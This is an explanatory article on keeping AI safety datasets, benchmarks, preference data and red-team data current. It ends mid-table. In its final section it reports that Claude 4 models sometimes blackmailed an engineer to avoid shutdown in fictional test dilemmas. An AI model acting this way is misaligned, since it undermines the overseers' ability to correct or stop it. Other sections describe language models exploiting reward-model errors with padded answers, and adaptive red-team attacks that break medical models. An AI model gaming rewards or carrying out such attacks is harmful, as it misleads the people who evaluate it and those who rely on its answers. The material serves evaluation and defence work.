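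Sudden change is also hard to detect automatically. Ming and colleagues compared their guardrail with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when prompts look unusual. AdaptiveGuard never reacted to one new kind of misinformation because the texts looked like ordinary prose, and its F1 score on them was only 18.8%.

### How self-training reinforces old errors

The scheme also requires that the right label for a given text never change. Piet and colleagues state this assumption, and it is reasonable for jailbreaks, since a prompt written to get around a model's safety training remains a jailbreak. The scheme therefore allows for input drift but not label drift, and hate speech has both.

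Suppose a platform bans political insults, and its training data contains 200 old posts like "what a gammon", all about dinner and correctly labelled harmless. The word then becomes an insult, and 100 such posts a week use it that way. Each week the classifier flags five of them and labels the other 95 harmless, and these labels go into the next training set. After ten weeks, that set has 1,150 such posts labelled harmless and 50 labelled as insults. If the posts offer no other clue, a classifier that learns these frequencies will put the chance of an insult at about 4%, even though all 1,000 new posts were insults.

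It has also become harder to correct. At the start, the maintainer would have needed just over 200 correctly labelled insults to outnumber the old posts, but ten weeks later they would need more than 1,100.

A policy change has the same effect but is more abrupt. The posts look the same as before, so the classifier keeps applying the old rule just as confidently, and every week adds more examples labelled under that rule. Reclaimed slurs lead to the opposite error. A classifier that flags a group's own use of a word as hateful will keep reinforcing that mistake through its own labels, and will remove posts by members of the group it is supposed to protect.

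The classifier's own statistics don't show any of this, because its predictions almost perfectly match the labels it produced. Only fresh human labels can reveal the problem, so a team that uses self-training for hate speech should have people label a random sample every month, including posts that the classifier passed with high confidence. The team should also record which version of the classifier produced each self-assigned label. When a word's meaning or a policy changes, the team can then delete the affected labels, or replace them with the help of a model given the new policy, without changing the human labels.

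### Checks before release

Whichever method produced it, the new classifier should take the same tests as the one it would replace.

Old test sets show whether an updated classifier has forgotten anything. Their labels have to match current policy, or a correctly learned policy change will look like forgetting. A useful starting point is Sangfor's rule, which allows a release only if F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. But the rule compares each version only with the one before it, so six updates that each lowered F1 on an earlier threat by four points would all pass, leaving it 24 points lower. Comparing the new version with the best score so far, as in Senarath and Purohit's measure of forgetting, prevents this gradual decline.

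New test sets show whether the update worked. They should include human-labelled examples of the new slang or topic, kept out of training, and a random sample of recent posts. Sangfor's 95% figure would be unrealistic for hate speech on most random samples, so it makes more sense to compare the detection and false-alarm rates of the old and new versions.

The last check is for false alarms, counted separately for each target group. An update about a newly targeted group can teach the classifier to treat any mention of that group as hateful. Omrani and colleagues warn about this kind of bias in datasets with a lot of abuse aimed at particular groups.

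The overall false-positive rate can fall even when an update makes a classifier worse for one group. For example, a test set might contain 500 harmless posts about each of four groups. The old classifier wrongly flags 25 posts in every group, or 5%. The new one flags 15 posts in three of the groups and 50 in the fourth. The overall rate falls slightly, from 5% to 4.75%, while the rate for the fourth group doubles to 10%.

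Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) found some evidence in *HateDebias* that sequential training can widen such gaps. They split 23,276 tweets at random into four sets and trained a classifier on each set in turn. They then compared false-alarm rates by the age, gender, country and ethnicity of the people who wrote the tweets, rather than the people the tweets were about. The average gap was 6.17 points after sequential training and 5.58 after training on everything at once, although the sequential classifier was slightly more accurate overall. The difference is small compared with the variation between training orders, and because the sets were random samples of the same tweets, the language did not change from one set to the next. Software also guessed the writers' age, gender and ethnicity from profile pictures, which is unreliable.

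Their way of tracking the problem is still useful. They record the gap for each attribute just after the update meant to reduce it, subtract that from the gap after the final update, and average the results. A positive average means later updates have undone some of the earlier work. A maintainer can do the same for each target group.

These tests need fewer posts if both classifiers are run on the same ones. With 500 harmless posts about a group, a 5% false-alarm rate has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so a rise to 7% could be chance. Counting only the posts on which the two versions differ is more informative. If the new version wrongly flags 20 posts that the old one passed, and passes eight that the old one wrongly flagged, the difference is 12. If the versions were equally good, chance would typically produce a difference of about √28, or 5.3, so a difference of 12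 is probably real. HateCheck's matching sentences about seven groups can supplement these tests with little extra work.

If the new classifier fails for one group, the maintainer can add harmless posts about that group, retrain and repeat all the tests. The old version can stay in service in the meantime.

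## Refreshing a benchmark while keeping its scores comparable

Tests go out of date just as training data does, but replacing the items makes new scores no longer comparable with earlier ones. If a model scored 80% last year and its successor scores 78% on this year's version, the successor may be worse, or the test may be harder.

A rolling benchmark is a test whose maintainers replace or extend the items on a schedule and publish each set as a dated version. The dates keep readers from mistaking a change in the test for a change in a model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes an index of AI ability that has had three named versions since 2024 and has changed scale at least five more times without a new name. After those changes, the same models typically scored between 0.56 and 0.88 times what they had before, so a model with 50 points could have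 dropped to 28 without behaving any differently.

### Separating the model's change from the test's

Dates show that the test changed, but not by how much. Running the old model on the new version is the most direct way to measure the change. In this invented example, the 80% and 78% scores are published, and the maintainers get the other two by rerunning the models.

| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
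|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% | 70% |
| New model | 91% | 78% |

The old model scores 10 points lower on the new version of the test than on the old version, so the test effect is −10. On the new version, the new model scores 8 points higher than the old model, so the model effect is +8. The two effects add up to the published change of −2, which is negative even though the new model is better because the new test is harder.

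Running the new model on the 2025 version gives another estimate, with a model effect of +11 and a test effect of −13. The two estimates often differ, which may mean that the new model saw the 2025 items in training or that it improved mostly on the older kind of prompt. Maintainers should publish all four scores rather than a single correction.

Rerunning an old model only works if it is still available and unchanged. Companies withdraw models and update them under the same name, as the HateBench rerun showed with GPT-4. Every comparison should therefore include some models that the maintainers can download and keep. For the others, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) offers a statistical method that can detect when a company has changed the model behind an online service. The paper analyses 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and for several of these benchmarks the method needs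 only about ten well-chosen items to estimate the full score.

The judge also has to stay the same. For a hate-speech classifier, the judge is a set of human labels made under guidelines that carry a date. For a chatbot, it is usually another language model, which decides whether each answer is safe. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) cites an analysis in which disagreement between such judges over individual items accounted for 44–61% of the total variance in safety measurements. Maintainers should save every response as well as every score, so that if they have to replace the judge, they can rescore the old responses without rerunning the models.

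### Anchor items and statistical linking

Anchor items are test items that maintainers keep unchanged across versions. If the old model is no longer available, its existing answers to those items can still be compared with a new model's. Suppose two versions share 50 anchors, and the old model got 40 of them right and the new one got 44. The new model scored 8 points higher, but with only 50 anchors the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. With 400 anchors it would be about 5.

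A more efficient approach uses item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability *θ* and each item has a difficulty *β*, and the chance of passing is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *β*)).

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) adds new items to an existing scale, on which a model passes an item half the time if its ability equals the item's difficulty. Nine reference models answer every item 40 times each, and these answers fix the difficulty of the first set. When new items arrive, the same nine models answer them too, and their pass rates are used to place the new items on the scale. For a newly released model, only its ability then has to be estimated.

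The formula also shows why adjusting everyone's score by the same number of points is wrong. If the old items have a difficulty of 0 and the new ones a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 1.4 drops from 80% to 60%, while a model with an ability of 3 drops only from 95% to 88%. Adding 20 points to the second model's new score, to make up for the first model's drop, would put it at 108%.

*Growing Pains* (Habba and colleagues, 2026) keeps the difficulty estimates of old anchor items fixed when new datasets are added to a test suite, so nobody has to rerun earlier models. In its experiments, which tested general ability rather than safety, 100 anchors per dataset gave estimates within 2–3% of the scores on the full datasets, and the rankings of models had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the full rankings.

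Running the same models on two versions of a benchmark can link their scores, even if the versions share no items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that students can rarely sit every version of an exam, whereas the same language models can answer every item. When only total scores are available, they can be linked by fitting a curve for each benchmark that relates its total score to a shared scale of ability, as *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) does. Total scores can't be used to identify individual bad items, however, so item-level results are worth keeping.

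The statistics rest on assumptions that safety tests may not meet. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differs from the human test data the standard methods were made for. The Rasch model also assumes that a single ability explains all the answers, so a more able AI model has a better chance on *every* item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that three factors were needed to explain most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. A benchmark that covers all three needs a separate link for each.

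Anchors can leak into training data, so it is safest to keep them hidden and compare scores on them with scores on fresh items of the same kind. An anchor's correct label can also change, as it has for "what a gammon" with no context. Current annotators should recheck the anchors before each release, and any whose label has changed must be removed.

### How AIR-BENCH Live updates itself

AIR-BENCH 2024 tests whether language models refuse harmful requests. Its risk taxonomy is based on government and company policies and has four levels, with 314 narrow categories at the lowest. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) describes a successor that updates both the categories and the prompts, mostly automatically.

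1. Software searches 16 sources of policy and legislation, including Congress.gov, the EU's AI Office and China's internet regulator. A language model picks out clauses that may be relevant and translates them into English.
2. Filters remove clauses about committees, budgets and procedure, and keep those that name a concrete harm a model could be tested for. A person reviews what remains.
3. A language model splits each clause into separate risks and works down the taxonomy from broad headings to narrow ones. It either matches a risk to an existing category or proposes a new one. A further check against the full list catches duplicates, and a person reviews the results.
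4. Language models write, criticise and revise eight prompts for each category, old or new. A person can pick the best five, but this step is optional, and otherwise the software keeps the first five. A model then translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

The first run added 21 categories, for a total of 335. The new categories include the theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks, faked media in elections and violations of children's privacy. They draw on 31 clauses from seven jurisdictions, but 10 of those clauses come from one document, the Generative AI Profile published by NIST, the US standards agency.

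The sources are all governmental, although the 2024 taxonomy also used company policies. A change like Meta's 2025 rewrite of its hate-speech rules would therefore not trigger an update. The software can add narrow categories only under existing headings, and people must make larger changes by hand.

### What the new prompts did to the scores

Naphade and colleagues replaced every old prompt, so the two versions share no anchors. Instead, they ran 14 models on both versions with the same judge. A refusal scores 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5, and full compliance 0. The table shows the English results for seven of the models, with their ranks among all 14.

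| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Rank, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 3, 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 4, 9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 5, 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 8, 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | 10, 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | 11, 7 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.20 | 14, 14 |

Models score 0.06 lower on the new prompts on average, but hardly any individual model's score fell by about that much. Kimi K2 scored 0.20 higher than Llama 3.3 70B on the old prompts but 0.02 lower on the new ones. Adding 0.06 to Kimi K2's new score to estimate its old one gives 0.68, but its actual old score was 0.81.

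Kimi K2's fall is far too large to be chance, since a score on the 670 English prompts has a margin of error of at most about 0.04. The added categories can't explain the fall either. They make up only 6% of the new test, so even if Kimi K2 had scored zero on them and 0.81 on the rest, its total would have been 0.76. Its exact rank is less certain, because five models scored between 0.61 and 0.65.

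Naphade and colleagues note that scores dropped most among the more compliant models, those that more often do what a harmful prompt asks. This is true mainly when models are ranked by their new scores, which a large drop itself lowers. On the 2024 prompts, Kimi K2, whose score later dropped sharply, was the fourth-safest model, while GPT-4o was the second most compliant and lost only 0.02.

Kimi K2 may have learned the old prompts, which were public, or it may refuse only requests in their rather artificial style. Half of the new prompts are also variants altered to make refusal less likely. A small set of newly written prompts in the 2024 style would help distinguish between these explanations. If Kimi K2 scored about 0.81 on those too, it probably hadn't just memorised the old ones.

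### Two perfect scores

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both versions because a filter outside the model blocked every prompt before the model could answer. These scores measure the filter and don't show how either model would respond to a harmful prompt that got past it.

A filter that blocked everything, including harmless questions, would also score 1.00. Naphade and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the filters reject benign requests. Surprisingly, the filters stopped every prompt in categories such as advice in heavily regulated industries, where several other models complied with nearly all of them.

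One possible explanation is that the companies' systems reacted to the tester rather than to each prompt. MLCommons warns that sending thousands of harmful prompts through an ordinary account would trigger providers' abuse detection, and it gets their permission before testing. Naphade and colleagues' results don't confirm that this happened, but sending a few harmless prompts from the same account would have shown whether the filter was blocking everything.

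A benchmark should report prompts blocked by an outer filter separately from refusals by the model, because the company can change the filter quickly and developers who access the same model another way may not have it. A score for the whole system is also useful, since users benefit from the filter.

### When one family of models writes and judges the test

Models from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family write, criticise and revise the AIR-BENCH Live prompts, and one of them judges the answers. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o, are among those tested. Naphade and colleagues acknowledge that using a single judge may have introduced bias.

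Using the same judge for both versions removes part of the problem. If the judge is 0.05 too generous to GPT-4o on both, the error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, but it still affects the ranking. Bias from the writing of the prompts doesn't cancel, because GPT-5.4 models wrote the new prompts but not the old ones. Other OpenAI models may find the new prompts easier to recognise as harmful. GPT-4o's small drop of 0.02 is weak evidence of this, because Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from other companies, dropped by the same amount.

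A second judge from another company would test the first weakness, and prompts from a second writer would test the other. People should also label a sample of answers that includes some from every tested model. The new prompts and human labels matter most, because two judges can make the same mistakes.

### SSP-Bench and stable rankings

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates a new test each time instead of maintaining one. It covers safety, false refusals, hallucination (making up facts) and privacy. Outside sources determine what counts as correct. Safety prompts are based on a public collection of real AI incidents, and factual questions are based on Wikipedia passages that contain the answers.

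Deniz and colleagues use three separate groups of models. Three small models give feedback while the software writes safety prompts, a larger group helps select the final items, and the final ranking covers only models outside both groups. This separation makes it harder for the generation process to favour the models being ranked. Replacing the three small models with much stronger ones barely changed the ranking.

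To find out whether regenerated tests agree, the team ran the whole process three times. On average, about 97% of pairs of models kept the same order on safety, 93% on false refusals and 87% on hallucination. This is good evidence that randomness in generation has little effect on the rankings. The runs used the same models and the same kinds of source, so they are weaker evidence about tests generated a year apart. The scores aren't tied to a fixed reference point, so interpreting a rise from 70% to 75% between years would again require rerunning the old models.

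The new benchmark's safety ranking was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from a fixed benchmark. Kendall's *τ*, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was −0.016. Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.8% on the fixed benchmark and 51.7% on the new one, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.6% and 99.1%.

The main reason was the mix of tests in the fixed benchmark, rather than the age of its prompts. The benchmark averaged seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether the model's output contains harmful language. A model that refuses a lot does well on the seven but produces little text for the other two to score. Using only the seven refusal tests raised *τ* to 0.670. Ai2, a research institute, found a similar mixture within a single benchmark, WildJailbreak. Its harmful prompts mostly measure safety, while its harmless ones are more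 closely related to general reasoning.

Deniz and colleagues conclude that this mixing is a general problem with fixed safety benchmarks, but their second comparison supports this less clearly. On the ten models also covered by HELM Safety, another fixed benchmark, the overall average had a *τ* of 0.600 with the new ranking and the refusal tests alone had 0.511, so separating the tests didn't improve the agreement. A maintainer should still check what a benchmark averages together before paying for new items, since publishing separate scores costs almost nothing.

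### AILuminate and LiveSecBench

MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark relies on hidden prompts. Its first version has 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public Practice Test and a hidden Official Test. MLCommons designed the two to be statistically equivalent, so a model that does much better on the practice prompts than on the hidden ones has probably been tuned to them.

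In 2026, MLCommons was still building a system that will use measurements to determine when to replace a prompt. Reasons for replacing one include that nearly every model passes it, it no longer helps tell models apart, or it duplicates other prompts. After each replacement, software will recalculate how well the test covers the 12 hazards, the range of difficulty and the variety of language, and people will write new prompts to fill the gaps. Qualified reviewers will handle answers that are hard for the automatic judge to score.

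MLCommons reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity under BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, compared with a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks assessed. The longevity score rates a benchmark's safeguards against ageing. Readers will be able to tell whether AILuminate scores stay comparable only once MLCommons has rotated some prompts and published results for the same models before and after.

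*LiveSecBench* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a Chinese-language benchmark with dated versions. The second, v251215, has 852 hidden questions and ranks 57 models. The team continually reviews the questions and drops those that most mainstream models pass reliably. It planned to add sections on image generation and AI agents in the next version, v260315.

Dropping easy questions lowers a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. If a model passes 90 of 100 questions and the team drops 40 that every model passes, its score falls from 90% to 83%. LiveSecBench avoids this problem by using Elo ratings, as in chess. A judge compares two models' answers, and the winner takes rating points from the loser. But an Elo rating depends on the opponents, so an unchanged model's rating can fall when stronger models join. The December 2025 ratings therefore show which models are ahead at that time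 but can't show whether models are getting safer.

DeepSeek-V3.2 is the judge for LiveSecBench and also a contestant, and it came eighth. People agreed with it on 98.5% of 200 sampled comparisons. But with 57 contestants, only about seven of those comparisons would have involved DeepSeek-V3.2's own answers, which is too few to show whether it favours them.

| Benchmark | Source of new items | Items public? | Link to earlier scores |
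|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-BENCH Live | New government policies; models write the prompts | Yes | Reruns all models on both versions |
| SSP-Bench | Fresh generation from outside sources | Yes | Compares rankings across runs |
| AILuminate | People, guided by measured gaps | Practice prompts only | Statistical methods, still in development |
| LiveSecBench | Incidents and user feedback, expanded by models | No | None between versions; ratings are relative |

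### The case against refreshing

Hidden items are harder to criticise. Anyone can read HateCheck's items and dispute a label, but outsiders have to trust that AILuminate's hidden prompts are sensible and correctly scored. MLCommons plans to publish its methods and keep a record of who wrote each prompt, when and why, and LiveSecBench gives developers detailed reports on their own models, but neither is as good as seeing the items. Maintainers could release items as they retire them, so that outsiders can check past decisions without seeing the current test. AIR-BENCH Live instead publishes its prompts, so they can enter the next models' training data as easily as the old ones did.

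Maintaining a benchmark also costs money every year after its release. AILuminate needs writers, reviewers, a stock of reserve prompts and agreements with the companies whose models it tests. Automatic generation is cheaper, but someone still has to check the labels and rerun the reference models. A small team that can't keep this up would do better to publish one careful fixed version with an expiry date than to promise regular updates and stop after the second release.

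The most serious objection to refreshing a benchmark is that its definition of safety can change along with its items. Suppose a model scores 80% in each of five areas, and the maintainers add a sixth in which it scores 40%. Its average drops to 73%, although it behaves exactly as before. Adding the area may be right, but the drop doesn't measure progress. AIR-BENCH Live's 21 new categories and LiveSecBench's planned sections both create this problem. Maintainers can solve it by publishing a score for the unchanged areas beside the new overall score, for as long as the old areas remain relevant.

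Maintainers can also raise or lower particular models' scores, even without meaning to, by choosing which items to drop. They can reduce this risk by setting written rules for replacing items before anyone sees the new scores.

### When to retire a test

A test can no longer rank models when the differences between their scores are smaller than its margin of error. With 200 items, a score of 97% has a margin of more than two points, so 96% and 98% are practically the same. For widely used safety tests, Deniz and colleagues report average scores of at least 99% in one collection of tests and 97.5% in another. Scores that high leave little to separate the models, so these tests are candidates for retirement as rankings. AIR-BENCH 2024 is still useful for ranking, because the 12 models without a blocking filter scored from 0.30 to 0.90 on it.

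A benchmark's age is a poor guide to when it needs refreshing. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 benchmarks, 29 of which had lost much of their ability to separate the leading models. The share was 54.5% among benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. Checking each year whether the scores still separate the leading models is more useful than giving a benchmark a fixed lifespan.

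A test can be worth keeping even when models score high on it. If a filter outside the model produced the high scores, the items may still be hard for the model itself. A test that every good model passes should be dropped from rankings, but it can still serve as a check before release, since a sudden drop from 99% to 90% would show that an update had broken something.

The case for retiring a benchmark entirely is stronger when its items have leaked widely, when its labels no longer match current rules and nobody can correct them, or when it measures something other than what its name suggests. Since benchmarks have no standard deprecation notice, maintainers can put the date, the reason and the name of any replacement at the top of the download page, and leave the final version online so others can still check old results. Before retiring the benchmark, they should run current models on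 both it and its replacement, because later models may never be run on the old one.

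## Renewing preference and red-team data for language models

Preference data and red-team data also age because their responses come from a model that developers soon replace. A person's choice between two model answers from 2022 is a weaker guide to preferences about a current model's answers, which may be longer, more fluent and wrong in different ways.

### Why a reward model becomes unreliable

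In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use human comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. If responses A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(R(A) − R(B))).

A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%.

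Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the problem to a change in the responses that the reward model has to score. In the terms used here, this is input drift. An invented example shows how it happens:

1. The original language model writes answers of 50 to 100 words. Annotators usually prefer the longer ones, because the short ones leave things out.
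2. The reward model learns to add a point for every 50 words. It correctly predicts that 73% of people will prefer a 100-word answer to a 50-word one.
3. Longer answers earn higher scores, so the language model starts writing 300 or 400 words.
4. The reward model now predicts that 88% of people will prefer 400 words to 300. In fact only 40% do, because the longer answer is padded.
5. The scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

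Collecting more comparisons of the original model's answers would not help, since none of those answers reaches 400 words. Ackermann and colleagues show that standard RLHF may miss the best result even with unlimited comparisons of that kind. A reward model is simpler than human judgement and can't fit every response equally well, so it best fits the kind it was trained on. Developers usually add a penalty, based on the KL divergence described earlier, for moving too far from the original model. The penalty limits the damage, but a strong one also limits how much the model can improve.

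In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) observed the problem at the AI company Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a language model to score well on only the first. The two reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores than the second, a sign that the language model was exploiting the first one's errors. The test probably understates the problem, because both reward models learned from the same older responses and may share some errors.

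### Weekly collection at Anthropic in 2022

Bai and colleagues addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons from their newest models. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two possible responses at each turn. In helpfulness conversations they picked the better response, while in red-teaming conversations they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response.

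| Part of the data | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several responses, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None | 67% |

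In each online round, the team trained the best model it could, collected comparisons of its responses, added them to all the earlier ones, and trained a new reward model and language model. RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, so the team gave crowdworkers several versions of the model at once.

Bai and colleagues explain that accuracy falls in the last column because two good responses are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. The drop doesn't mean that the reward model was out of date, because it had trained on all three parts. To measure staleness, a team would have to train one reward model with the newest batch and one without it, then test both on the same new comparisons.

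A similar test compared the language models themselves. One model was trained on the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three parts. The amount of data and the training settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

This is good evidence that the updated data was better, but not that its newness was the only reason. Bai and colleagues think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, and the newer responses were also of higher quality. The experiment covered only helpfulness, and the online data included no red-team comparisons, so the results don't show whether weekly updates make a model less harmful.

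### Fresh batches for Llama 2

Meta did something similar on a larger scale for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote prompts and compared responses in weekly batches, producing more than 1.4 million comparisons. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons of responses from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses unlike those in its training data. The chat models improved as the batches arrived, but the amount of data also grew, so the improvement can't be attributed to fresh responses alone.

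Meta also found that using only the newest material can make a model worse. In one part of the training, the current model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the next version learned from the one with the highest reward. The third version learned only from the second version's answers, and it got worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta added the best answers from all earlier versions, which is the same remedy as replay in classifiers. It reports a considerable improvement but gives no figures.

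Meta also kept older public comparisons in its data and saw no harm from them. Its final safety reward model was right on 74.7% of Anthropic's red-team comparisons but only 64.5% of Meta's own safety comparisons. Testing it only on the older public data would have overestimated its accuracy on Llama 2's responses by about ten percentage points. The age of the data is only one possible reason for the gap. Another is that Anthropic dropped the comparisons in which crowdworkers expressed the weakest preference, while Meta kept its near-ties, on which the reward model was right only 55.3% of the time.

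### Getting more from old comparisons

New human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones instead. The weight of a comparison is

(chance that the current model writes A / chance that the old model wrote A) × (the same ratio for B).

If the current model is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. If it is a tenth as likely to write either, the weight is 0.01. Training the reward model this way gives the most weight to the old responses that most resemble current ones. Ackermann and colleagues retrain it several times as the language model changes. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, the method did significantly better than standard RLHF. It uses no new responses or labels, so better annotators can't explain the gain. This supports the idea that the change in responses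 was part of the problem at Anthropic.

Reweighting works less well the more the models differ. Suppose that, of 1,000 old comparisons, ten have a weight of 50 and the other 990 a weight of 0.5. By a standard formula, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², all 1,000 together provide about as much information as 39 equally weighted ones. The method also assumes that people would still make the same choices, so it can't correct comparisons that a policy change has made wrong.

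Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same ageing problem in DPO and a remedy called online DPO. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a new training pair. This produces fresh pairs without people having to label each one, but the quality of the labels depends on the reward model, so people still need to compare some of the current responses to check it.

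*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that a model didn't always learn most from fresh pairs of its own responses, and that the quality and variety of the responses also mattered. A maintainer with a weak model may do better with pairs from a stronger one.

### What the released Anthropic data offers today

Anthropic released its comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which researchers still use. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) uses the helpful part as its main training and test data and reports 169,000 pairs in the whole dataset, close to the 162,000 that Bai and colleagues describe. The weekly updates were part of Anthropic's project in 2022, and anyone who downloads the dataset now gets the data those updates had produced by then.

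The harmless part is older, since about 42,000 of its 44,000 comparisons come from the early assistant. Responses in this part average 46 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 234 in Meta's data.

The dataset also has few good examples of how to handle a harmful request. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations ending in the response marked as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the assistant declined or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the assistant failed, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense, and 43.7% were harmful. Crowdworkers had often chosen between two bad responses. These comparisons were always poor examples, but their flaws matter more now that current models can produce much better responses.

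*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the HH labels are unreliable. It counts 321,600 samples, nearly twice the number of pairs, so it is unclear what it flagged. The estimate is plausible because Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, though such disagreement can reflect different tastes as well as mistakes.

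One repaired version, HH-Golden, replaces the preferred responses with higher-quality ones. *PLC-DPO* (2026) trains on both this version and the original. A reward model trained on HH-Golden may learn only the difference in style between preferred and rejected responses, as can happen with contrast sets written half by people and half by a language model. Including weak responses from the model that wrote the preferred ones among the rejected responses could prevent this.

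HH is still useful for comparing training methods because everyone can use the same data. A developer who wants to teach a current model how to respond to harmful requests should collect new responses.

### Reusing human red-team conversations

Anthropic's red-team dataset is a separate collection of whole conversations. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful responses and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, the whole set would cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, not counting staff time.

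About 46% of the red-team attempts targeted a single model, which had only a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Just 20% targeted models trained with RLHF, which became harder to provoke as they got larger. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the data also reflects their habits. According to the dataset's documentation, Anthropic hosts the data but does not maintain it, and it "will remain as-is".

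A maintainer can send the opening messages to a current model, but later messages are harder to reuse because they respond to what the old model wrote. If the current model declines at the first turn, the crowdworker's second message may make no sense. Someone then has to continue the conversation, and the new responses need new ratings.

### Red teaming that adapts to the current model

In adaptive red teaming, an attacking program reads each answer from the tested model and uses it to choose the next message. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, used this method to test 15 language models on medical safety.

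The robustness test included a sixteenth model, and the median score on a standard set of medical exam questions was 86%. The team then took 100 questions that each model had answered correctly and let the attacking program alter them over up to five rounds. On average, the models answered 94% of the altered questions incorrectly, and the most resistant model failed on 69%. On 192 open-ended health cases, the six best models failed more than 70% of the time under similar attacks.

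The 94% counts a wrong answer in any round as a failure, so it is higher than the chance of failing on one altered question. But nearly all the models failed within three rounds. If the rounds were independent, a 94% failure rate over three rounds would still mean a failure rate of about 61% per round. Some of the correct first answers may also have been lucky. Asking the unaltered questions several times would show how many.

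Pan and colleagues suggest that high scores on the fixed questions may reflect memorisation. The results don't establish this, since a model that understood the medicine could still fail under pressure. They do show that a model with a high score on fixed questions can still answer unreliably in a difficult conversation. Three of the study's four parts were adaptive. The fourth, on invented or incorrect medical facts, used fixed questions, so its failure rate of over 74% is not evidence for adaptive testing.

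The same process can supply training data. A team saves each conversation in which the current model failed, checks that the response really was wrong, and has someone write or choose a better one. The team should then run the attacking program again on the retrained model. Conversations where the model did well are also worth keeping, as in adversarial rounds for classifiers. Pan and colleagues' program altered the exam questions in six ways, and a model trained only on those kinds of alteration might improve only on them.

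User reports can reveal failures that testers and software did not find. Sangfor similarly updates its guardrail after misses in real use. User reports are not a representative sample, since many people who get a needless refusal rephrase the question instead of reporting it. Some reports may also be mistaken or malicious. Staff should reproduce each failure on the current model and remove personal details before writing training examples from it.

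### Does adding the failures fix the cause?

When a model fails a test, the obvious response is to train it on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the harmful action. It also tried data in which the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice.

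| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
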